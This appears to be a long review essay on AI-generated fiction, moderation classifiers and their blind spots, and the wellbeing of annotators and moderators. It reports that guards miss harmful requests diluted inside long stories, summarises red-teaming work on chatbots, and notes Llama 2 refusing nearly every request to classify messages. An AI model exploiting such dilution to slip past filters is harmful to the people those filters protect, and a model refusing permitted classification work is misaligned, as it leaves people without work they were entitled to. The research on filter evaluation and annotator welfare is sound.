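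The case for firm limits is strongest where children may be reading. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026), advisers warned OpenAI that adult mode could encourage unhealthy attachments, and faulty age checks could have given millions of minors access to explicit content. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reports that Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found that the promised guardrails for teenagers weren't working as described.

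Reliable age checks would address much of that objection, but they wouldn't settle how to handle sexual violence. OpenAI applies the same rule, with the same vague exception for art, to stories that treat rape seriously and stories that present it as exciting. Banning the subject would also remove serious fiction, while a permissive rule depends on the model to distinguish between the two kinds of story.

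Working instructions for causing harm do the same damage whoever reads them and whatever story surrounds them. A thriller rarely needs exact quantities, so a writer usually loses little if the model leaves them out. Writers lose more when a company also limits less detailed material. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will withhold practical weapons details from teenagers even without any sign of violent intent, and that OpenAI can end chats that fixate on violence. Those measures could also affect a teenager who is writing a war story.

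### Relying on a provider's safeguards alone

Developers designed these safeguards mainly to protect the person making the request and anyone the output might harm, but researchers sometimes rely on them as the only protection for annotators. Someone who asks for a gory story has chosen to read it, while an annotator rating the same story for suspense may have had no warning. A model can follow every rule in the Model Spec and still write a scene that would upset this annotator.

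The safeguards may also differ between a chatbot and the programming interface (API) that researchers often use to collect stories. OpenAI says its Model Spec describes the model, not the whole product, which can include monitoring and other protections. A team that tries a few prompts in ChatGPT may therefore not have the same protections when it collects a thousand stories through the API.

Refusals would have provided little protection with WildChat's prompts. About 40 in a random 100 are explicit. If a model refused 23% of those, as the older models did, about 31 would still get a response. Some of those responses might be tame, but a person or a program would have to check the stories to find out.

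Refusals also distort the results because models refuse some subjects more often than others. If one model declines the darkest prompts and another answers them, the first model's stories will be milder for reasons unrelated to its writing ability. Researchers can reduce this problem by recording every refusal, the model version and the date, and by comparing models only on prompts that all of them answered.

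Refusals have become harder to count. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 72% of GPT-4o's 144 bare refusals used identical wording, so a simple text search would find most of them. Newer models vary their wording and give reasons. Safe completions are even harder to detect because they may contain a full story that differs from the one in the prompt.

Models used as judges can also refuse. Koenitz and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to rate the benchmark's results, and the model's safety filter blocked it from rating two results from a puzzle task. They kept ratings from an older Claude model instead. A team without another set of ratings might pass such items to human annotators, who would receive the texts that a filter had marked as dangerous.

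## How well do automatic filters judge fiction?

A research team with a thousand generated stories can run them through a moderation classifier before anyone reads them. A small classifier can score more than 200 short texts a second on one graphics chip. But developers mostly built these classifiers for online comments and chatbot conversations, which are usually shorter than stories and rarely include villains.

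### From a story to a score

Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, describe one such classifier in detail. Its input is a list of labels, such as "sexual content", followed by the text. Software splits all of this into tokens, and a neural network converts each token into a list of numbers that depends on every other token. The numbers for a label therefore reflect the story as well. A smaller network reduces them to a single number, s, and a formula turns s into a score between 0 and 1:

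score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The score is 0.5 when s is 0, about 0.88 when s is 2, and about 0.12 when s is −2. GLiGuard assigns a harm category to any text that scores at least 0.5 for that category. Its developers trained it on labelled examples, repeatedly adjusting the network to bring its scores closer to the labels.

A high score usually shows how confident the classifier is rather than how severe the text is. OpenAI describes its scores as the model's confidence that a text breaks the rule for a category. A plainly described punch could therefore score higher than a murder the author only implies. Some services report severity separately. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety does so, according to *ExpGuard* (2026).

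The threshold determines how many stories the classifier flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 stories are harmful. The table shows invented but plausible results for one classifier at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Stories flagged | Harmful stories among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 | 20 | 80% | 40% | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 36 | 60% | 72% | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 150 | 45 | 30% | 90% | 0.45 |

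Lowering the threshold catches more of the harmful stories but adds false alarms. Researchers often combine the two measures into one, called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is highest at the middle threshold, but a team that wants to protect its annotators might prefer the lowest threshold because it misses only 5 harmful stories. For the same reason, the classifier with the best published F1 may not be the best one for protecting annotators.

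Thresholds also mean different things for different classifiers. *Digital Guardians* (2025) reports a recommended threshold of 0.7 to 0.9 for research with Google's Perspective, while Zhao and colleagues used 0.1 for Detoxify in WildChat. A score of 0.5 would count as toxic under the WildChat threshold but not under the one recommended for Perspective.

### Word lists, classifiers and guards

The simplest filter is a word list, which flags any text containing a listed term. Anyone can see why it flagged a story, but it ignores context, so it treats a character who shouts a slur the same as one who objects to it.

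A trained classifier can take the surrounding words into account. Detoxify was trained on large collections of toxic comments. OpenAI's moderation service covers more categories, including sexual content and self-harm, and the company has replaced its underlying model several times. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) describes a recent version as distilled from GPT-4o (trained to imitate that larger model) and supporting nearly 40 languages. Results for the 2023 versions may not apply to this newer one.

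The third kind of filter is a guard, usually a language model trained to judge whether a text is safe. Some guards also accept a written policy, so a team could ask them to flag torture and ignore fistfights. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 models follow such policies. Each policy had about 20 rules, and the model had to list exactly the rules that a conversation broke. The best model, GPT-5.5, did this in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent. The figure fell to 35.3% when some rules made exceptions to others, and to 12.9% when the policy used invented concepts.

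This is a strict test, because one wrong rule out of 20 counts as a failure. OpenAI has also released stronger models since. But the drop caused by exceptions matters for fiction, because a rule such as "Flag cruelty unless the story condemns it" contains an exception.

### Most real television scripts failed the test

The most direct comparison of human and generated fiction used American television. In *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024) started with the 1,392 episodes in the first seasons of 100 popular shows. They collected up to three plot summaries per episode, ranging from a sentence or two to a scene-by-scene account, and replaced most of the characters' names. They had GPT-3.5 write two scripts from each summary and GPT-4 write one. OpenAI's moderation service scored all 9,927 generated scripts, along with 81 real ones. It sometimes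 gave the same script different scores, so the researchers ran each script through it at least 20 times.

The service flagged 18.6% of what GPT-3.5 wrote and 17.2% of what GPT-4 wrote, compared with 69.1% of the real scripts. It flagged half of the real scripts from shows rated TV-PG, the mildest rating in the collection.

These figures are hard to compare because the real scripts were much longer. They averaged 11,728 words, while scripts from the chosen prompt averaged 576 words in a pilot test, so the service had about 20 times as much text in which to find something objectionable. If each 576-word stretch had an independent 18.6% chance of being flagged, the service would flag about 98% of full-length scripts. The audit therefore can't show that human writers produced harsher scenes than the models did.

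The service's violence scores were by far the highest, and superhero shows such as *Luke Cage* and *Daredevil* had some of the highest flag rates. Animated comedies such as *South Park* scored high for harassment. Mahomed and colleagues estimated the service's hidden threshold for each category from the highest score that was not flagged and the lowest that was. The estimates were about 0.62 for violence, 0.53 for sexual content and 0.42 for harassment.

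Many of these flags were probably correct by the service's own standard. *LMSYS-CHAT-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) defines five of OpenAI's categories. It defines violence as content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury", and hate as content that expresses, incites or promotes hatred of a group. Under the first definition, a murder in a detective show counts as violence even if the whole episode condemns it. The high flag rate is therefore a poor measure of the service's accuracy, but it does mean that readers can tell almost nothing from a violence flag about whether a story endorses violence.

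The audit also found that the service usually flagged scripts more often than the summaries they came from, so checking story prompts alone would have missed many of the flagged scripts. The exception was GPT-4's scripts from the longest summaries, which the service flagged less often than the summaries themselves, perhaps because GPT-4 had left out some of the violence.

### Wording, intention and instructions

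In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) gave four language models separate rules for three things that a general "harmful" label mixes together: offensive wording, the author's harmful intention, and details that would help someone do harm. The last two roughly match the distinction between endorsement and usable information.

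The models were good at finding offensive wording, but they often flagged jokes, quotations and mild language too. They were much worse at recognizing harmful intentions. In a set of online comments, GPT-5.2 found 94% of those with offensive wording but only 33% of those with harmful intentions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 91% and 25%.

The models also confused harmful intentions with harmful instructions. When one user asked how to kill someone and avoid being caught, Llama 3.1 judged that the message broke the rules against both, although it expressed an intention and contained no instructions. In a set of chatbot conversations, the four models judged both rules correctly in only 6% to 17% of the cases where only one was broken.

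GPT-4.1 scored the texts, and fixed formulas turned its scores into the answers treated as correct, so some of those answers were wrong. Five people also labelled 200 of the texts, and their majority label matched the formulas' answer in 82% to 98% of cases, depending on the rule. None of the collections consisted of stories. Fiction would probably make intention harder to judge, since a murderer who narrates a novel can sound sincere without speaking for the author.

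Smaller guards have similar trouble with wording. Zaratiana and colleagues found that GLiGuard labelled a question about whether to "charge people for a newsletter" as non-violent crime. In *YouthSafe* (2025), a guard flagged playful role-play with film characters such as Deadpool as violent because it contained words like "murder". Neither study reports how common such mistakes were.

### How much do two filters miss together?

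People can find a filter's false alarms by reading the stories it flagged, but its misses are harder to find because nothing draws attention to them. The overlap between the stories two filters flag gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by catching, marking and releasing some fish, then counting the marked ones in a second catch.

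In WildChat, Detoxify flagged 8.12% of users' messages, OpenAI's service flagged 6.05%, and both flagged 3.73%. Suppose that neither made false alarms and that each was equally likely to catch a harmful message whether or not the other did. OpenAI's service caught 3.73 of the 8.12 percentage points that Detoxify found, or about 46%. If it also caught 46% of all harmful messages, then its 6.05% represents:

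6.05% / 0.46 ≈ 13.2% of all messages

The two filters together flagged 10.46% of the messages and missed about 2.7%, roughly a fifth of the harmful ones. By the same calculation, 8.1% of the chatbots' replies were harmful, and the filters missed about 19% of those.

The assumption of independence is probably wrong, because both filters are likely to catch crude language and miss politely worded abuse. If a further 5% of all messages were harmful in ways that neither filter could detect, the true total would be about 18.2%, and the filters would miss 42% of it. The calculation could also overestimate the number of misses if each filter specialized in a different type of harm, since their overlap would then be small.

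The other assumption is that there are no false alarms. Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one filter had flagged and found that most were toxic, but some may have been harmless. If 20% of the messages flagged by only one filter were harmless, the estimated total would fall to about 10.9%, and the filters would miss 16%.

The calculation also treats "harmful" as a single category, although the two filters use different categories. It therefore can't show that the filters miss a fifth of harmful stories. It does support running two different filters, since each found many messages that the other missed.

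### Story requests that passed the filter

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues collected a million conversations between members of the public and 25 language models. OpenAI's service flagged about 5% of them. The researchers then read some of the unflagged conversations and found examples that the service should have flagged.

Several of the missed messages involved fiction. One user asked in a few plain words for a story about sexual violence, another wanted chapter ideas for an erotic story, and a third asked for a story in which a teacher sexually abuses a student. Other users supplied violent scenes, including a long one in which a captive is tormented.

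The shortest requests weren't disguised. They may have scored low because they named a subject without describing it. If so, the finished story could still trigger a flag. The long violent scene is more worrying because it resembles text that an annotator might have to read.

The researchers tested a newer version of the service on 110 messages, most of them harmful ones that its predecessor had missed. Its F1 was 0.36, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4. Testing a filter on its past mistakes exaggerates how often it fails, so these scores don't show how it would perform on ordinary messages. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised GPT-3.5's F1 from 0.45 to 0.64. Llama 2 scored 0.00 because it refused nearly every request to classify a message, as if it had been asked to write the harmful text.

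In 2026, Zaratiana and colleagues noticed that GLiGuard similarly missed some harmful requests set inside elaborate stories, such as a thriller about a programmer who discovers a security flaw. They suspect that the length and detail of the story diluted the signs of harm. They also found that some apparent mistakes were errors in the test. For example, one prompt labelled unsafe asked for the driver's licence number of Frodo Baggins, a fictional character.

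### Long stories hide short scenes

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) measured this dilution by inserting harmful texts into harmless Wikipedia passages and testing 15 guard configurations at lengths from about 250 to 32,000 words. Average recall fell from 76% at the shortest length to 25% at the longest. When the researchers filled the space with copies of the harmful text instead, recall fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the decline came from dilution rather than length itself.

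The guards differed widely even at about 1,000 words, the length of a short story. Llama Guard 4 found 25% of the harmful texts, down from 56% at 250 words, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard found 82%, down from 84%. The exact figures may not apply to fiction, because a violent scene often fits the tone of the pages around it, while the Wikipedia articles used as background here are unusually dull.

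Some filters can also process only a limited amount of text. According to *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026), KNNGuard was designed for inputs of up to 256 tokens, which is less than a page. If software cuts a story off at such a limit, the filter never receives the ending.

Splitting a story into chunks and checking each one reduces both problems. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a version of this method raised the average performance of six guards by 22%. But each extra chunk adds another chance of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flags 2% of harmless chunks, and these mistakes are independent, it will flag a harmless story of 20 chunks about 33% of the time. Short chunks, like any excerpt, also make it harder to judge whether a story endorses what it depicts.

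### Filters disagree, especially about people

The choice of filter can also affect which characters remain in a set of stories. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared two word lists, two trained classifiers and three guards on more than 300,000 sentences from the web. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The kappa between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard was 0.60, but Llama Guard 3 scored only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard.

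The guards' criteria partly differed. Among sentences that the word lists and classifiers had passed, about 69% of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property or privacy. Those categories matter to a company but have little to do with whether a story would upset a reader.

The filters also flagged some groups more than others. The table shows the share of sentences flagged, depending on whom they mentioned.

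| Sentences mentioning | Sexual word list | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47.3% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |

All these rates are high because the comparison used only sentences that at least one word list or classifier had already flagged. The largest gap was for Central Americans. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences that mentioned them, compared with 26.2% for other regions.

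These gaps don't prove that the filters react to the group names themselves. The sexual word list matched 99.3% of the Central American sentences, so many of them may have come from pornographic or escort websites. A better test would compare sentences that differ only in the group they mention. Whatever the cause, if a filter removes more stories about transgender characters, those characters become rarer in the stories that annotators see, which adds a form of erasure to whatever bias the model already had.

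Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those flagged by the word lists and classifiers and 91.3% of those flagged by the guards. These percentages are not error rates, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters disagreed and asked whether to remove each one rather than whether it was harmful. The students agreed with each other on 85% of their decisions, with a kappa of 0.46.

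Tests on fan fiction suggest that some disagreement is unavoidable. Wolska, Schröder and colleagues (2022), in *Trigger Warnings*, trained classifiers to predict whether writers had put a violence warning on their stories. The classifiers used methods that are now old, and their F1 scores ranged from 0.585 to 0.798. Writers warn about a whole story without marking the relevant passage, so Wiegmann, Rakete and colleagues (2024), in *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?*, had people label 4,135 passages for eight common warnings. They concluded that labelling is subjective and that automatic detection is difficult but feasible. Similarly, the language model that Gupta and colleagues used on WildChat was less accurate at identifying explicit content than at identifying fiction.

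### A filter as a first screen

Even an imperfect filter can make annotators much less likely to read a harmful story. In the invented batch of 1,000 stories, someone who reads 50 at random has about a 93% chance of reading at least one harmful story. If the team removes every story that scores above 0.8, the chance falls only to about 80%. With a threshold of 0.2, it falls to about 26%.

The lower threshold also flags 105 harmless stories. Discarding them would make the sample tamer and could favour whichever model writes in a style the filter doesn't flag. The team can avoid some of this by using the scores to decide which stories a person should check first, not which to remove. That preserves the sample, but someone still has to read the flagged stories.

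A team can check how well a filter works on the team's own stories by labelling a random sample by hand, including some stories that the filter passed. A small sample gives limited reassurance. If 100 unflagged stories all turn out to be harmless, up to about 3% of the other unflagged stories could still be harmful.

Stereotypes like those in the stories about Maria need a separate check that compares many stories at once.

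## What does reading harmful text do to annotators?

Even a good filter misses some harmful stories, so somebody will read them. Most of what researchers know about the effects comes from content moderators, who decide whether posts on social media and similar services should stay up. Many do this full time, and their material includes photographs and videos of real abuse. Their experience shows what heavy exposure can do, but it is only a rough guide to the effects on someone who rates 50 stories for a university study.

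### Symptoms among content moderators

Moderators have reported anxiety, depression and symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*). The PTSD symptoms include unwanted memories of the material, avoiding reminders of it, and changes in mood and thinking. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes one moderator with PTSD. A single case shows that moderators can develop the disorder, but not how often they do.

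Vicarious trauma is a lasting change in how someone sees themselves, other people and the world after repeated exposure to other people's suffering. For example, a moderator might come to believe that most people can't be trusted. Secondary traumatic stress is closely related and refers to PTSD-like symptoms that come from the same kind of exposure. Researchers often measure the two together.

For *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed 160 moderators at one international company. About 24% had moderate to severe psychological distress, and 34% scored at a level associated with clinical depression. In an earlier survey, which anyone with the link could answer, the figures were 35% and 48%. Distressed people may have been more likely to answer the earlier survey. This bias is less of a concern in the newer one because about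 80% of the company's moderators took part.

How often moderators saw distressing material also mattered. On a distress scale from 0 to 40, those who saw it every day scored 4.5 points higher than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less often. The last two groups differed by only about 0.2 points, so distress seems to jump with daily exposure instead of climbing steadily. The pattern for secondary trauma was similar.

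This doesn't prove that the material caused the distress. The moderators reported how often they saw things they found distressing, and someone who is already depressed may find more things distressing. Spence and DeMarco also had no comparison group from another job. Half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support said the change had improved their wellbeing.

### Following moderators over time

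Surveying the same people repeatedly can show whether their wellbeing declines. In *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) repeatedly surveyed 311 moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing company that also employs the researchers. All the moderators were offered resilience training. Their average score for secondary traumatic stress barely changed and stayed in the range the scale's developer considers low. Burnout rose slightly, and satisfaction from helping others fell slightly.

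But only 131 of the 311 had a third set of scores. The table shows average secondary traumatic stress on a scale from 10 to 50. The last row is calculated from the other two.

| Moderators | 0–3 months in the job | 5–10 months | 11–16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a score | 21.10 | 21.50 | 21.16 |
| The 131 with all three scores | 20.19 | 20.44 | 21.16 |
| The 180 without a third score | 21.76 | 22.27 | unknown |

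The people who dropped out of the data had been slightly more stressed than those who stayed. Comparing the start and end figures in the first row therefore hides a rise of about one point among the 131, although a rise that small could be due to chance. Some of the missing 180 had not worked there long enough to take a third survey. Others may have left the company or stopped answering, but Savio and colleagues couldn't tell which.

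The study can't separate the effects of the training from those of the work because it had no group without the training. TaskUs also screens applicants for traits it thinks will help them cope, so its moderators are a poor guide to how unscreened students would react.

### Half an hour of hateful comments

The experiment in *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a student annotator's situation. Most of the 80 participants, recruited in South Korea, were in their twenties and had no experience as moderators. Each person judged 100 news comments, half of them hateful, in a single session.

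Twenty of the 80 participants read the comments in their original wording, which took about 18 minutes on average. Their mood score, on a scale from −24 to +24, fell from 12.0 to 2.0, and their fatigue rose. The other 60 read comments with softened wording or hidden targets, and their mood fell by a similar amount.

This is good evidence that people feel worse immediately after such a task, but it is less clear how much of the change came from the hateful content. Nobody judged 100 harmless comments for comparison, so some of the change may have come from the tedium of the task. The participants had also watched a one-minute meditation video just before the first mood survey, which may have raised their starting scores. The second survey came immediately after the task, so it is not known how long the low mood lasted.

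Some participants worried that the text was affecting their opinions as well as their mood. One had thought some baseball players had done nothing wrong, but began to doubt this after reading comments attacking them. A story that repeatedly presents one group as dishonest might have a similar effect, even if it upsets nobody.

### The Kenyan workers and the courts

Filters that shield people from harmful text depend on workers who read and label it. In 2023 the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers, paid less than $2 an hour, to label text for its safety systems. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) cites the investigation as evidence of low pay and inadequate psychological support.

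The Kenyan case is important because the workers were labelling text, not videos. It also shows how working conditions can add to the strain of reading the text. A worker who badly needs the money can't easily turn down an upsetting batch. Participants in Pranav and colleagues' workshop pointed out that non-disclosure agreements, which forbid people to discuss their work, can also cut workers off from help. But an investigation like the one in Kenya can't show what share of labellers become ill, or how much of the harm comes from the text rather than the conditions.

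Courts have started to treat this kind of harm as a workplace injury. Spence and DeMarco mention a Spanish ruling that a moderator's mental health condition was due to the work. They also mention that Meta, which owns Facebook, settled a case accusing it of failing to protect moderators from psychological injury, though a settlement doesn't establish that the accusation was true.

The standard American manual of mental disorders, DSM-5, includes repeated exposure to traumatic material at work in its criteria for PTSD, and moderators have also relied on this in several lawsuits, according to Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*. These cases concern sustained exposure on the job, so they provide little evidence about a student who reads a few unpleasant stories.

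### Surveys of people who rate AI output

AI companies have surveyed some of the people who read their models' output. DeepMind did so while developing Sparrow, a chatbot trained to follow rules such as not making threats. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), some people tried to make Sparrow break a rule, and others read finished conversations and judged whether it had. DeepMind then asked them whether the language had affected their wellbeing more than similar work without harmful language would.

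Of the 209 raters who read finished conversations, 13 (6.2%) said it had. Among people who tried to provoke Sparrow, 12 of 533 completed surveys (2.3%) contained the same answer.

These figures are low partly because people saw little harmful language. Only 14 of the 120 people in two pilot studies of the provoking task thought they had encountered any. The 6.2% is a share of all 209 raters, including any who read nothing harmful. If only 50 of them had seen harmful language, for example, the 13 would be 26% of that group.

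Glaese and colleagues were surprised by the low numbers, because in an earlier DeepMind study 62.3% of raters had said that labelling toxic text affected them more than other language work. They suspect the numbers were lower because they mixed harmful and harmless tasks and let people skip some, but they didn't test this. The two studies also used different raters and methods.

In their comments, two raters said they skipped a conversation about sex because it made them uncomfortable, and another said one about suicide was sensitive. But raters saw each conversation before deciding whether to skip it, so they could already have read the part that bothered them. The same can happen to someone rating a story with violence at the end.

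Anthropic ran a similar survey during its early red-teaming, which means trying to make a model produce harmful output. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that a small group of reviewers read transcripts of these attempts and then rated ten feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The average was 0.31 for "upset", 0.24 for "afraid" and 1.73 for "attentive". Several reviewers wrote that they enjoyed the work.

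Those averages come from 49 responses by a pool of 15 people, who answered irregularly. The average "upset" rating of 0.31 means the ratings added up to about 15. That could be 15 responses of mild upset, or three responses of 4, one of 3 and the rest 0. The second possibility would be much more worrying, but both give the same average. The survey also had no ratings from before the task.

### What the AURA interviews add

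For *AURA* (2024), Zhang, Amores and colleagues, a team mostly from Microsoft, surveyed 67 content moderators, data labellers and red-teamers in 2023, and interviewed 22. Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average, and typical sleep was between "fair" and "good". But people who spent more hours a week on the material tended to sleep worse (a correlation of 0.36), as did people who worked for longer without a break (0.43). Squaring these correlations shows that the two factors could each account for only about 13% and 18% of the variation in sleep, respectively.

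Some people were much worse off than average. One could no longer watch or listen to stories involving severe violence or crimes against children. Another had less empathy than before, and a third felt both hardened and oversensitive.

Annotators becoming hardened can also affect the research. One participant said that frequent exposure could cloud a person's judgment. An annotator who has read 200 violent scenes might rate the next one as less disturbing than a new reader would, so the scores could drift during a long study.

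Red-teamers described a different problem, moral injury, which is distress at having violated one's own values. They have to think like an abuser, and Zhang and colleagues found that the better they were at drawing out harmful text, the worse they could feel about themselves. A researcher who writes prompts asking for cruelty might feel the same distress, while someone who only rates finished stories has less reason to feel responsible for them.

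The AURA sample came through companies and personal referrals, and about a third of those surveyed worked with images, video and audio as well as text. The results therefore can't show how common these problems are or what text does by itself.

### Why people might not report harm

Surveys can underestimate how much a task upsets annotators. Paid annotators may hide their distress because they fear losing work, and students may hide it because they don't want to disappoint a supervisor. People who hate a task may also leave before anyone surveys them. Surveys can also overestimate harm, since a question about it may lead someone to blame the task for a bad day.

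Low use of support services is weak evidence that people are fine. At a 2023 event, over 2,000 volunteers tested chatbots, and the organizers called the event safe because nobody had used the on-call therapists. Gillespie and colleagues object that people may avoid help because of stigma, pressure at work or fear for their jobs. They also found little research on how red-teaming affects the people who do it.

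### A full-time job or an afternoon

The amount of reading varies widely between these groups. In *Directed Social Regard* (2026), four part-time annotators labelled potentially toxic text for about 20 hours a week over eight weeks, which is less than a moderator would read but more than a student volunteer would. The student in the last row of the table is an invented example.

| Reader | Time spent on the task |
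|---|---|
| Most people in the AURA survey | 30–40 hours a week |
| Red-teamers in the AURA survey | About 15 hours a week |
| Annotators in *Directed Social Regard* | About 160 hours in total |
| Participants in Park and colleagues' experiment | 18–26 minutes on average |
| A student rating 50 stories of 400 words | About two hours in total |

A full-time labeller who works 35 hours a week for 48 weeks spends 1,680 hours a year labelling, which is 840 times as long as the student spends. The student's reading is also mostly harmless. If 5% of the stories contain something harmful, as in the invented batch used earlier to test filters, the student will read two or three of them. The number could be much higher with story prompts from WildChat, since about 40% of those are explicit.

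Most students therefore seem unlikely to develop a lasting disorder. Feeling worse for an afternoon is much more plausible, given how far people's mood fell in Park and colleagues' short experiment.

### Why a few stories could still matter

Hours are a crude measure of exposure because, as Kirk and colleagues argued, surprise may also matter. One participant in Park and colleagues' study wanted time to prepare mentally before seeing hateful wording, but that is one person's preference, not a measured effect.

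Stories also require more attention than comments. Moderators often decide on a post in 10 to 30 seconds. A person rating a plot has to read the whole story closely, remember who did what to whom, and may have to return to the worst scene to score it.

Good fiction is supposed to absorb its readers, and knowing that a character is invented may not fully protect them. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual woman they knew wasn't real. Even those who communicated with her only by text showed physical signs of stress, though weaker ones than people who could see and hear her. Unlike story raters, however, these participants were causing the apparent pain rather than only reading about it.

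Fiction could also be easier to bear than a moderator's usual material, since no real person was hurt. Many people choose to read frightening novels, but an annotator doesn't choose the story and may feel obliged to finish it.

Personal history may matter more than any of this. Spence and DeMarco cite a review of research on lawyers and other legal workers, which found that people with a history of trauma were more likely to have secondary trauma. A scene of domestic violence that bores one annotator could bring back terrible memories for another, and a research team usually won't know which annotators have such memories.

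None of these studies measured harm among people who rate generated stories. The closest evidence comes from work on hateful comments and chatbot conversations, which are shorter than stories and usually have no plot, so claims about how surprise, length and immersion affect annotators are still reasonable guesses.

### Reading abuse aimed at one's own group

The same story can affect two annotators very differently, especially if it insults a group that only one of them belongs to. One participant in Park and colleagues' experiment said that hateful comments about a gender would hurt more if it were the participant's own.

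Even small university projects can include annotators who have experienced abuse. *ToxiREX* (2026) lists the people who labelled toxic comments in six languages, many of them students. Of the 16 who described their own experience, five had been the target of toxic language. Two of those five, both undergraduates, had been targeted extensively.

Pranav and colleagues held a workshop where 16 queer people with backgrounds in AI discussed four kinds of AI system. The four who considered data annotation worried that queer annotators routinely have to read hatred of people like themselves, on top of the hostility they already face elsewhere. In countries that criminalize homosexuality, these annotators may be unable to explain their distress to an employer or a therapist without endangering themselves. The group raised these concerns after half an hour's discussion and did not measure harm.

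Research teams can make the imbalance worse with good intentions. People who belong to a group often notice stereotypes that others miss, so a team may want them to judge the stories about that group. Suppose 50 stories in a batch of 1,000 insult disabled people, and each annotator reads 50 stories. If the team assigns stories at random, a disabled annotator will read two or three of the insulting ones on average. If the team instead sends that annotator the stories that seem to need a disabled reader's judgment, the annotator could read all 50 insulting ones.

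## What do researchers check before annotators see a story?

A research team can read every story before its annotators do, run the stories through a filter, check only the human writing the team started from, rely on the AI company's safeguards, or check nothing. Published studies of stories include examples of all five.

Several of these studies tested new ways to generate fiction. *BiT-MCTS* (Li, Zhang and Wan, 2026) had a model invent the climax of a Chinese story first, then work out what followed and what led up to it. *A Character-Centric Creative Story Generation via Imagination* (Park, Kim and Jung, 2024) used computer-generated pictures to make characters more vivid. *Collective Critics for Creative Story Generation* (Bae and Kim, 2024) had a group of models criticize and revise each story. In *LLM Review* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), models reviewed one another's science fiction.

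*STORYWARS* (Du and Chilton, 2023) collected stories that strangers had written together online, one chapter at a time. *STORYALIGN* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model, which scores stories to predict which one readers will prefer. *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) created a game in which students read a passage sentence by sentence and guessed where a machine had taken over from a human writer.

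The table compares their checks with those of Masoudian and colleagues, who measured gender bias in children's stories. These studies are examples, so they can't show how common each practice is.

| Study | Check on content | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Zhang and Wan | Manual review of every story that annotators would rank | No overtly harmful story |
| Dugan and colleagues | Automatic filter on generated text, with a cut-off of 35.5% | No count of removals |
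| Du and Chilton | Two automatic filters on human-written stories | 40,135 of 76,000 stories left after all cleaning |
| Xia and colleagues | GPT-4o on all human-written stories, and a manual check of 10 | Nothing sensitive |
| Park, Kim and Jung | Reliance on OpenAI's safeguards | No figures |
| Li, Song and colleagues | None mentioned in the ethics statement | No figures |
| Bae and Kim | No filter | No figures |
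| Masoudian and colleagues | No filter, on purpose | No figures |

Only Li, Zhang and Wan and Dugan and colleagues describe checking the generated text itself.

### Checking the source stories instead

Du and Chilton used OpenAI's moderation service and Detoxify to remove stories with sexual content, threats, insults, hatred or self-harm. They also removed very short stories, garbled text, stories in other languages and stories with poor ratings. Together, these steps removed nearly 36,000 stories, so the number removed for harmful content alone is unknown. The final collection still has horror, war and crime stories, although the filters may have reduced their number.

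Du and Chilton scored their models' writing with automatic measures, so their check mainly protected people who would later use the collection. A team that recruits annotators also needs to check what the models write, because Mahomed and colleagues found that a filter can flag generated television scripts more often than the summaries they came from.

Xia and colleagues used GPT-4o to check all their human-written stories for violence and explicit material, and it flagged none. They then read 10 of those stories at random and found nothing sensitive. In their ethics statement, they describe no check of the model-generated stories, which their annotators also ranked. In one test, two annotators independently ranked 16 Llama 3.1 70B stories for each of about 100 premises, or roughly 1,600 stories in total.

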